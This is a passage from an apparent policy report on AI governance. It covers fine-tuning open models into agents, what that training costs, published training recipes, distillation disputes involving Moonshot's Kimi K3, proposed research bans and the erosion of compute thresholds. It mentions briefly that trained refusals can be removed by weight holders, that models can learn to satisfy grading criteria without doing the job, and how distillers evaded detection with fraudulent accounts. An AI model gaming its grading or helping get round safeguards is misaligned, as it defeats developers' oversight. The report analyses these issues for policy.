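- from 31.0% to 43.4% on the DeepSWE test
- from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks
- from 1.4% to 12.1% on Terminal-Bench 3 and from 0% to 7.6% on its revision, Terminal-Bench 4
- from 1 to 5 of the 20 tasks in SWE-Marathon, which asks for complete systems.

Surge AI sells training tasks, so it has an interest in showing that expert-written ones work. But four of the tests came out after the company had collected its data, so the tasks were probably not fitted to them. A more important limitation is that K2.7 Code was already an agent. The small model in *Arctic-SWE* very probably was too, since it could fix 47% of the bugs before any further training. These two experiments therefore show how much outsiders can improve an existing agent. The earlier experiments and that of Zhao and colleagues are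 better evidence about turning a weak agent into a capable one.

Outside training can also matter less than the next release. Kimi K3 scored 69% on the DeepSWE test, far above the 43.4% that K2.7 Code reached after its extra training, although the two runs may have used different scaffolds.

### What a run costs

Together AI used 64 H100s for six days, or 9,216 GPU-hours. Rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract, but at $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, the run would cost between $18,000 and $37,000. Mehta and colleagues also used 64 chips, and even a month of training on that many at $4 per GPU-hour would cost less than $190,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model.

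Supervised training is far cheaper still. Pan and colleagues' 491 runs contain about 9 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), and training went through them at most five times. That takes about 9 × 10^18 FLOP at the usual six operations per weight per token. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed would need around six hours. Even if the real run was half as efficient, the computation would have cost less than $50.

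Getting the recordings is the expensive part. Yang and colleagues capped each attempt by the teacher at $2, so their 17,906 attempts cost at most about $36,000, about the same as Together AI's reinforcement learning run at the high price. Pan and colleagues say they stopped at 491 successes mainly because of their budget. Getting the tasks to run also took them about 200 hours of human work.

These figures leave out salaries and failed attempts. Together AI first tried reinforcement learning on four versions of Qwen3-32B that had already been trained to imitate Claude, and none had improved after 100 rounds. Training on two other sets of tasks, or without the model's long reasoning, brought little improvement. The final run also needed a cluster with more than 1,000 processor cores to run the tests, since each round started 512 isolated copies of software projects at once. Someone repeating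 the work wouldn't have to pay for the failed attempts, because Together AI published its data, code and logs, and public collections of tasks are now far larger.

So the cost of training doesn't protect a tool-only regime against a company, a university group or a well-funded criminal organisation. It may still stop a lone amateur from doing reinforcement learning on a large model, but the amateur could download a trained agent that somebody else has published.

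### What the training adds

The training seems mostly to make existing ability more dependable. Before training, K2.7 Code failed 83 tasks on the DeepSWE test in Mehta and colleagues' own run. The median failure still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, the model built nearly everything in a list of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, which made 16 of 137 tests fail. After training, it put them where the specification said and passed all 137.

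The team concludes from comparisons like this that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and that training taught it "a way of finishing work". After training, the model checked every requirement, wrote tests from the specification instead of from its own code, and kept track of what it wasn't allowed to break. It also took fewer steps, a median of 98 per task instead of 150.

Yue and colleagues, whose 2025 work Mehta and colleagues cite, make the stronger claim that much of the gain from this kind of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks comes from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce occasionally. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten will solve it at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time. Training that makes the occasional success a regular one can greatly raise the score on a test that allows a single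 attempt, but someone who can check the answers could get much the same result by running the original model repeatedly.

There is some evidence that training does more than this. K2.7 Code solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 before training and five afterward. But it attempted each task only once, and a model with a true success rate of 3% or 4% could plausibly solve none, so the result doesn't rule out that the model already had the ability.

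Either way, the base model matters a great deal, which makes it hard to apply Aguirre's condition that a passive system must stay passive under modest modification. If agentic ability is largely latent, testers can only find out whether a model meets the condition by modifying it themselves with the best data and methods available. They would also have to guess how much the data and methods will improve, because the result has to hold for as long as copies of the model exist. Testers can't count on the model's trained refusals either, because anyone who holds the weights can remove them.

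### Where the training fails

Weak starting models gain less from imitation. Pan and colleagues trained two models on the same 491 recordings, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose by about 9 points while the 32-billion-parameter model's rose by nearly 14. *SWE-Dev* (2025) also found that additional recordings helped larger models more. In reinforcement learning, a weak model fails all eight attempts at most tasks, so it learns nothing from those tasks. Together AI had this problem when it tried the tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-smith. However, a model's size is becoming a poor predictor of how weak it is. *Arctic-SWE*'s model has 4 billion parameters, but its starting score was well above those of the 32-billion-parameter models of 2025.

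Long tasks are harder to train on because a single score at the end covers hundreds of actions. If the model finds the right fix in ten steps and then edits files at random without doing any damage, the attempt counts as a success, and the algorithm reinforces the aimless editing along with the fix. Together AI found that this could make training collapse. It now ignores attempts that run out of time or steps, so the model gets credit only when it deliberately submits its work.

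Agents trained by imitation also struggle with long tasks. Yang and colleagues' agent got into sequences of ten or more repeated actions in over a quarter of its runs, compared with under 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 89% of runs with such a sequence failed. More than half of its failed runs hit a limit on cost or steps. The stronger models of 2026 do better but still struggle. K2.7 Code failed 15 of the 20 SWE-Marathon tasks, which can take an expert up to 400 hours, and over 90% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.

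The most serious gap is in work that no program can check. Software comes with tests, but a negotiation, a fraud or a laboratory experiment gives slow, ambiguous feedback, and practising in the real world is expensive and easy to notice. Researchers have had some success using written criteria instead of tests, for following instructions and for some open-ended reasoning, but a model can learn to satisfy the criteria without doing the job.

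Skills learned on checkable tasks may instead carry over to other work. Surge AI's researchers report that training on office tasks, with no programming in them, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. That gain is modest, and it is in programming, where gains are easiest to measure. It is much less clear whether practice on code makes a model good at running a business or deceiving people over several weeks. This uncertainty is little comfort to regulators worried about hacking, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. But if they are worried about agents that gather money and influence, the conversion experiments prove less than their scores suggest.

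### Why people would make tools into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will make this conversion because agents perform better. The argument is both economic and technical, and despite the title, it doesn't depend on the software wanting anything.

The economic half of the argument is that waiting for human approval slows decisions. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. The better the AI gets, the more a human supervisor holds it back. Supervisors may also stop being useful. In chess tournaments where people played with the help of programs, the human players added a lot at first. From around 2007, according to Gwern, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, including misclicks.

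The technical half of the argument is that agency improves thinking as well as acting. A system that can choose which data to look at, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run will learn more from the same resources than one that can't make these choices. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent will do at least as well as a tool, and better where acting helps. An agent can always decline to act and simply report its answer, so it can do anything a tool can.

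The proof is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the agent has learned when to leave things alone, which takes a lot of data, and because it compares performance without counting accidents. A hospital that would have to pay for an agent's mistakes might sensibly buy the tool instead. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. Strict liability is supposed to discourage adoption in this way, but it won't deter an anonymous person who has downloaded a model and has nothing to lose.

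A rival view is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge, fixed collection of text, and that agentic training adds comparatively little. The experiments on K2.7 Code fit this view fairly well. If it is right, tools can be nearly as intelligent as agents, which would seem to help a tool-only regime, but turning a tool into an agent also takes little further training. *llms as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that tool-like language models may be fairly harmless themselves and still give later agents a head start.

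### Whether a non-agentic design would be harder to convert

A different kind of model, however, might be harder to train to act. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues have proposed a design called Scientist AI, which would build theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions with probabilities, without having goals of its own. An ordinary language model learns from text written by people pursuing goals, so it picks up much goal-directed behaviour before anyone trains it to act. A model that had learned only to explain and predict might have less of this behaviour to build on.

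However, anyone who has the weights can build an agent around such a model. Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern credits with the idea of tool AI, described a tool as software that calculates the best action and displays it, and an agent as software that calculates the best action and carries it out. He found it reassuring that programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out. But a scaffold could add the second step to a Scientist AI. It could list possible actions, use the model to estimate how likely each is to bring about a certain result, carry out the most promising one, and repeat. The whole system would then pursue a goal even though the model has none.

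Such an agent might be slow and clumsy. Somebody has to list the possible actions, and the number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of steps. Further training could fix some of this by teaching the model to propose good actions directly, unless the weights were somehow resistant to it.

The conversion experiments described above all started from ordinary language models, most of which had already learned to follow instructions or use tools, so they don't test Bengio's hope or show how hard a Scientist AI would be to convert. A fair test would start with a Scientist AI and a language model that predict equally well, give both the same scaffold, data and training budget, and compare the resulting agents.

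## Published methods, data and training environments

If governments stopped every new release of weights, people would still know how to make them. An early statement of this problem came from Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's thesis. He argued that AI rules rest on a "Big Compute" paradigm, in which capable models need enormous data centres that regulators can find. He thought five developments could undermine this, and their initials spell SHADOW:

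- small models, which reach dangerous capabilities with little computation
- hidden models, which nobody reports or registers
- augmented models, which somebody has improved after their original training
- decentralised processes, such as training on scattered machines instead of in one data centre
- open-weight models.

Kembery wrote that under Big Compute, giving away the weights and training data of a leading model would be "financial suicide". Two years later Moonshot gave away the weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, so the largest models now spread too, not only the small ones he worried about. He recommended that governments look beyond computation to algorithms and data. Both are widely available, as is much else that a newcomer would otherwise have to work out alone.

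### What a newcomer can skip

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 explained how to train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It also reported that two popular alternatives, scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible solutions, had failed. A newcomer could therefore start with a working method and avoid some of the approaches that had failed. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle with a small model for about $30.

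Reproducing it on a larger model was harder. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the published algorithm on the same model and at first got only 30%. They reached 50% after making several changes, which they also published. DeepSeek's paper had left out important engineering details, but others supplied them within two months.

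Moonshot also published its methods in 2026. Its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said that the company's core techniques and papers are public, according to *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. One of these techniques, Attention Residuals, changes how information passes between the layers of a network. Moonshot described it in a technical report in March, four months before launching K3, so a ban on releasing K3's weights would have come too late to keep the method private.

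A complete recipe saves a newcomer much more work. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, released OLMo 3 with its training data, code, settings and intermediate versions. Anyone can see which text the institute collected, how it filtered it and when it changed the mixture. They can also resume training from an intermediate version. Nvidia has since published much of the data and code behind its Nemotron 3 models.

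The newcomer still has to pay for the computation. The larger OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. On H100s at 40% of their peak speed, this would take about 800,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.6 million to $3.2 million at $2 to $4 per hour. Leading systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they are much more capable than OLMo 3.

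Published recordings of successful agent runs let newcomers train a model without paying a stronger one to generate the runs. Yang and colleagues, who spent up to $36,000 on attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published the 5,016 runs they used for training. Someone who downloads them doesn't need an account with Anthropic, so Anthropic can't notice and block the work. The cloud company Nebius later published about 67,000 runs from an open-weight model. Recordings do go out of date, because a model that is already better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably has little to learn from imitating it.

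Training environments should stay useful for longer, because the model practises in them and may find better solutions than anyone has recorded. An environment consists of tasks, the software in which the model acts and a program that scores the result. Prime Intellect, an American startup, opened its Environments Hub in August 2025 for sharing environments in a common format. Sharing them saves others the kind of work that took Pan and colleagues about 200 hours.

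Three months later, the company used environments from the hub to train INTELLECT-3, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 512 H200s over about two months. At the same rental prices, that would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million. The company published the model with the training software and environments. It had trained its two earlier models, INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2, on machines in several countries, which is what Kembery meant by decentralised processes. But the best environments may not be public. Surge AI, for example, sells expert-written tasks like those that improved Kimi K2.7 Code.

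INTELLECT-3 also shows why a ban on releasing weights would still matter. Prime Intellect started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai had released, and so avoided the initial training, which is the most expensive part. Papers, recordings and environments do not contain the broad ability that a model gets from that training. If releases stopped, a newcomer would have to train a base model or use an old one.

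### How distillation transfers ability

Distillation lets a developer copy some of that ability from a stronger model without having its weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defines it as training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model so that the student learns to replicate the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

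A customer of a closed model usually sees only its text. The student therefore trains on pairs of a prompt x and the teacher's reply, a sequence of tokens y_1, …, y_n. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the total, and one to which it gives 50% adds only 0.7. The student thus changes most where the teacher surprises it.

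Distillers can use a closed model to help build a training environment, as well as to collect recordings of its outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that accounts the company traced to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. They also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek could use those grades as scores in reinforcement learning. Other distillers generate tens of thousands of new tasks.

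Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is cheaper than discovering the same capabilities independently, because the teacher's developer has already paid for the failed experiments and the student gets a usable example at every step, even on tasks it would always fail by itself. A Qwen model scored 47% on AIME 2024 when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, and 73% when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs instead.

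Distillation does not replace the initial training, though. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. If each contained 10,000 tokens, which is probably an overestimate, the total would be 34 billion tokens, or less than 0.2% of an initial training set of 20 trillion. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times, likewise concludes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

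### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build the model. White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had claimed that authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Such watermarks would be strong evidence if somebody published the tests. But Kratsios gave neither a source nor technical grounds, as the Japanese site @IT pointed out in *AIにもサプライチェーン管理が必要？* (2026). In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s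 Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) found researchers making the same complaint.

Anthropic gave more detail in February, when it said that Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to collect examples of coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. It also said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these claims, which concern earlier Claude models rather than Fable.

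Some evidence came from outside the government and Anthropic. Users shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, then found that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's outputs, though some could have come from text people had posted online. It doesn't show which Claude model produced the outputs or how much they contributed to K3.

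Moonshot had denied the rumours the day before Kratsios spoke. 李 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Huang said K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture and that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model. Huang credited a new training method that gets twice as much out of the same data, along with two changes to how the model handles long inputs and passes information between layers. His denial does not rule out that Moonshot used some of Claude's outputs in late training. But even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3's release, accepted that distillation could not explain the model's performance.

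After the official accusation, a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, joked that the company deserved a Guinness record. He said Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, leaving 15 days to distil Fable, train K3 and release it, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. He left out that Fable had been available in June, before the government's order led Anthropic to take it offline. Even with that earlier access, there was very little time to build a model of K3's size, but a few weeks could be enough for some late fine-tuning. Beijing first responded directly on 27 July, when the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) defended distillation as common in both countries.

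Three American agencies repeated the charge in a September advisory, summarised in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They named Fable 5 as a source for K3 and GPT-4o as a source for Kimi K2, and called distillation a "critical core" of how six Chinese companies develop models. They described the companies' methods in detail but apparently gave no verifiable evidence linking Fable 5 to K3. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

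OpenAI also reported a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and believed that a core group of those behind it had ties to Moonshot. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) raises the possibility that the campaign helped build K3. The campaign started on 1 July, but the surge OpenAI described came on 24 and 25 July, after K3's launch, so most of the campaign would be more useful for a later model.

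It seems likely that Moonshot trained on some of Claude's outputs, but doubtful that Fable explains most of K3's ability. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question of how much distillation helps Chinese developers in general, claimed in a July statement on open weights that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them. The measured lag of four to eight months fits this claim, but it would also fit if published methods and Moonshot's own research accounted for most of the progress.

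The delays reported at two Chinese companies after American companies made distillation harder are better evidence that it matters. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The same safeguards slowed Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. These accounts are anonymous, and both companies also face new limits on renting American chips abroad.

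That supports Stout (2026), who argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the company running a model is best placed to stop distillation, because it sees new accounts, payments and patterns of queries long before a regulator could. He prefers this remedy to restrictions on weights. The September advisory goes further and suggests that companies secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers, which would also hurt honest customers suspected by mistake. Both approaches protect only closed models, and distillers can train on the outputs of open ones such as DeepSeek-V3.2 instead.

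Under tool-only rules, distillation should therefore help weaker developers catch up with the best model they can query, but it is much less useful for going beyond that model. If a cap limited the most capable models, distillation alone would probably not get anyone far past the cap.

### Restricting the research itself

New algorithms could carry them past it, so some people want to regulate research as well as models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out such a plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The 10^24 limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's training cap. People could keep using existing AI systems.

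The authors expect algorithms and data to keep improving before the agreement takes effect, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then be more capable than one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. If research continued afterwards, the same limit would allow increasingly capable models. The authors therefore also want to prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence, such as work on more efficient training algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. A good method for training large models on scattered home computers would make verification harder, because inspectors look for large clusters of chips. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means.

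These rules would restrict some uses of what is already public more than others. Repeating the larger OLMo 3 run would slightly exceed the prohibited level, and repeating the smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, would need approval. But Pan and colleagues' training on recorded runs took about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of even the lower threshold. If regulators counted the computation that went into the base model, the total would be far over the limit, but they would still have to find out that somebody had done the fine-tuning. The agreement could prohibit research into better agent training, but people would still know the existing methods.

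Enforcement is the most obvious difficulty. Scher and colleagues consider limits on training practical to verify because advanced chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Ideas for better algorithms are harder to control because researchers can test them on a small model for very little money, as the Berkeley group did, and share them in conversation.

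However, the ban can be useful without catching every researcher. Progress in AI depends on large teams that publish, compare results and test promising ideas at great expense. The ban could end funding, conferences and most corporate jobs, and the few people who carried on in secret would probably make much slower progress. Whether that is slow enough depends on how close existing methods are to producing dangerous capabilities, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken their proposed agreement, and that there isn't yet the political will to adopt it.

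Restricting research in this way would severely limit scientific freedom. A government would have to decide which mathematical and engineering ideas people may work on, and question researchers about their work. The authors admit that their agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, although they think the current path creates more. The restrictions would also face legal obstacles in the United States. Stout notes that export rules generally don't cover freely published software, and that the main emergency-powers law for sanctions exempts informational materials. He is writing about model files, but the case for exempting research papers is even stronger.

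In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The hydrogen bomb programme had been secret for decades, whereas most AI research has been public from the start.

A ban could also hold back safety research. Scher and colleagues need that research because their halt is supposed to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Safety researchers often work on training methods. They helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI follow people's intentions, and it also made chatbots much more useful. Anthropic's July statement mentions recent work with the company AE Studio on modular training that might make open-weight models safer. A regulator would have to judge, before anyone had run the experiments,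 whether such a project was mainly about safety or would also increase capabilities.

Testers checking a supposedly passive model need the same recordings, environments and training methods as someone trying to turn it into an agent. The regime could license a few laboratories to keep and improve this material in secret. That would preserve some testing, but it would exclude the independent researchers who now check the claims of companies and governments.

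A narrower rule would leave public research alone and require companies to protect what they have not published. Closed developers already keep most of their training methods and environments secret for commercial reasons, so the rule would require them to change relatively little. It would not affect DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish their methods by choice.

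## How falling training costs undercut compute thresholds

Better methods also reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, which is a problem for any rule that sets its limit in FLOP. A compute threshold works only while dangerous models take more computation to train than the threshold allows and inspectors can find training runs of that size. Both conditions become harder to meet every year, though estimates of how fast differ enormously.

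### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes falls like this to chips that perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms that need fewer operations to reach the same result.

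Chips improve fairly slowly. Pilz and colleagues report that operations per dollar grew about 1.4x a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 1.5x. Algorithms seem to improve faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites yearly gains of about 1.3x from hardware and 3x from algorithms in the price of running open-weight models at a fixed test score.

Cheaper chips don't get anybody under a threshold, because a run of 10^25 FLOP is 10^25 FLOP on any hardware. They make it easier to break the rule unnoticed, since more people can afford the run and it takes fewer machines. Better algorithms make it unnecessary to break the rule at all. ("Algorithms" is a loose word here. It includes better training data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suspects is behind most of the gain.)

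### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a capability takes C operations to train today, the threshold is T, and the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the capability takes C/g^t operations. It reaches the threshold when C/g^t = T, so

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is 100 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, developers could train models as capable as today's best under that limit in about 4.2 years (ln(100)/ln(3)).

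Because of the logarithm, a stricter threshold adds little time, and the result depends mostly on g. Making T ten times lower adds 2.1 years when g is 3x a year, but only ten months when g is 16x.

### Where the rates come from

The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well each predicted text from standard collections. The paper fitted a formula in which the error falls as model size and data increase and as the years pass. The computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year. People usually round this to 3x. The estimate leaves out everything developers do after the initial training, such as teaching a model to reason.

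*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that the computation needed to train a system to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The paper combines 38 benchmarks into one scale and models a system's score as k ln(F) + b, where F is its training computation and b rises as methods improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The paper estimates Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168.

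The estimated rate of progress is uncertain because k is in the denominator of an exponent and could be estimated only from twelve of Meta's Llama models. The first two Llama generations imply progress of 4x or 5x a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20x. The full range is from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher identified the smallest training run that had reached a given score by each date. He did this for each score on an index of ten benchmarks and drew a trend line for each. On the median line, the training compute needed falls by 16x a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of the data falls by about 60x.

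Each line is based on very few models. One line implies an implausible 30,000x a year, partly because it starts with Grok 3, which took a huge amount of computation to train, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched its score about a week later with much less. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average fell to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, so the median is the safer estimate.

Two Alibaba models make a high rate of decline more believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training computation, equivalent to a reduction of about 40x a year. The newer model takes more computation to run because it is a reasoning model, but even the base versions of the two models were very close in ability.

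The table shows what each estimate means for the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, and others are the researchers' own judgement. A dash stands for a missing figure.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Years to reach the threshold | Years over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x | 4.2 | 2.5 to 7.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1x to 50x | 2.6 | 1.2 to never |
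| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x | 2.0 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| Scher, median | 16x | – | 1.7 | – |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20x | 2x to 200x | 1.5 | 0.9 to 6.6 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60x | – | 1.1 | – |

### Which rate matters for followers

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, which is how quickly the cost of repeating an existing result falls, from frontier progress, which is how much the leaders gain from better algorithms. Unlike the leaders, followers know the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can distil the leader's model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate to isolate the effect of a model's own training run, but a regulator worried about followers should count them.

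For someone trying to match an existing model, then, 3x a year is too low. The disagreement over the right figure is also narrower than the headlines suggest. A critic who called Scher's method unreliable still forecast that the computation needed to reach a particular score would fall about 13-fold in the next year, while Scher forecast 20-fold. For planning, 10x to 20x a year seems reasonable. At that rate, a threshold with a hundredfold margin would last about two years or less.

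That rate applies to abilities somebody has already built. If a cap stopped everyone from training the next generation of models, followers would have no stronger model to distil and no proof that the goal was reachable, so they would have to rely on the slower progress at the frontier. The threshold would therefore fail first for models as capable as today's best, and last longer for the more capable ones that tool-only rules are most meant to prevent.

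Followers also can't use everything the leaders know. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that the smallest training run by a major developer to reach a modest score on a broad exam shrank 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025. Techniques private to individual companies contributed about as much to this as shared progress did. A newcomer can use the shared progress, but has to distil, steal or rediscover the private techniques.

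A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about a sixth of the older design's computation to get the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the gap keeps widening with scale, much of the measured progress came from running a few good ideas on more and more chips, and would fade once the number of chips stopped growing. However, the experiments were tiny, and applying their results to real models requires extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude.

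*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to be large. A compute cap would give them a strong reason to look for methods that work well just below it.

### How efficiency helps followers and leaders

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a medium-sized company and a hobbyist, each with a fixed budget, none of whom can yet afford to train a model with some ability X. As efficiency improves for all three at once, the large developer gets X first, then the company, and finally the hobbyist. This is the access effect, in which more people reach a given level of capability as its price falls.

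But a fixed budget also buys a better model every year, which is known as the performance effect. By the time a hobbyist can afford to train a model with a given capability, large developers have moved well beyond it. In practice, large developers have also raised their spending faster than everyone else, which widens the gap. They should therefore encounter dangerous abilities first. Society then has until smaller developers can afford to train models with the same abilities, known as the access effect, to prepare defences, perhaps with the help of the large developers' stronger models.

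Under a fixed cap in FLOP, leaders can no longer pull ahead by spending more on training, so followers close in on them and defenders lose some of their advantage. The performance effect also continues under the cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a legal run at the limit a year from now would match a run at six times the limit today. If regulators set the cap just below the compute a dangerous model needs today, law-abiding companies with the best researchers would probably be the first to build one.

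### What a count of training compute misses

Some techniques improve a model while adding little to its total training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning training improved results on science and mathematics tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. It also cites estimates of 5x to 30x for individual techniques applied after the initial training. Scher believes that for most models in his data, this later training used less than 10% as much compute as the initial training. If so, a rule that counted the later training would raise those models' totals by less than a tenth, even though the gain is equivalent to multiplying the initial compute several times.

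Letting a model reason for longer or try many times can also improve its results without adding to training compute. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments may have to monitor how people run models if this extra computation makes them dangerous, though he notes that it may take clusters large enough to be under inspection anyway. Scher doubts that the expense of running models would stop many criminals, and cites an experiment in which language models developed software exploits for about $24 per success. Scher's critic answered that running costs matter for harder tasks near the limit of what models can do.

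The formula for t assumes that a newcomer trains from nothing, and its largest omission is downloaded weights. Someone who downloads Kimi K2.5 gets a model that Epoch AI estimates took roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and pays for none of that training. Fine-tuning can add so little computation that, if the law counts only new computation, this person stays far below a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, even though the model's original training exceeded it.

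For any ability that a released model already has, t is therefore zero, whatever the value of g. Efficiency gains matter for abilities that no released model has yet. If a regime restricted the release of general models, it would still face the access effect, but its thresholds would at least delay followers by the number of years in the table. If it allowed release, followers could skip that wait each time a company published its weights.

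### Repairing the threshold

Regulators could in principle keep up by lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller training runs. The next table shows how many H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, would finish a run at the threshold in 30 days if regulators started at 10^24 FLOP and lowered the limit at the same rate as efficiency improved.

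| Gain per year | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 970 | 320 | 110 | 36 |
| 6x | 970 | 160 | 27 | 5 |
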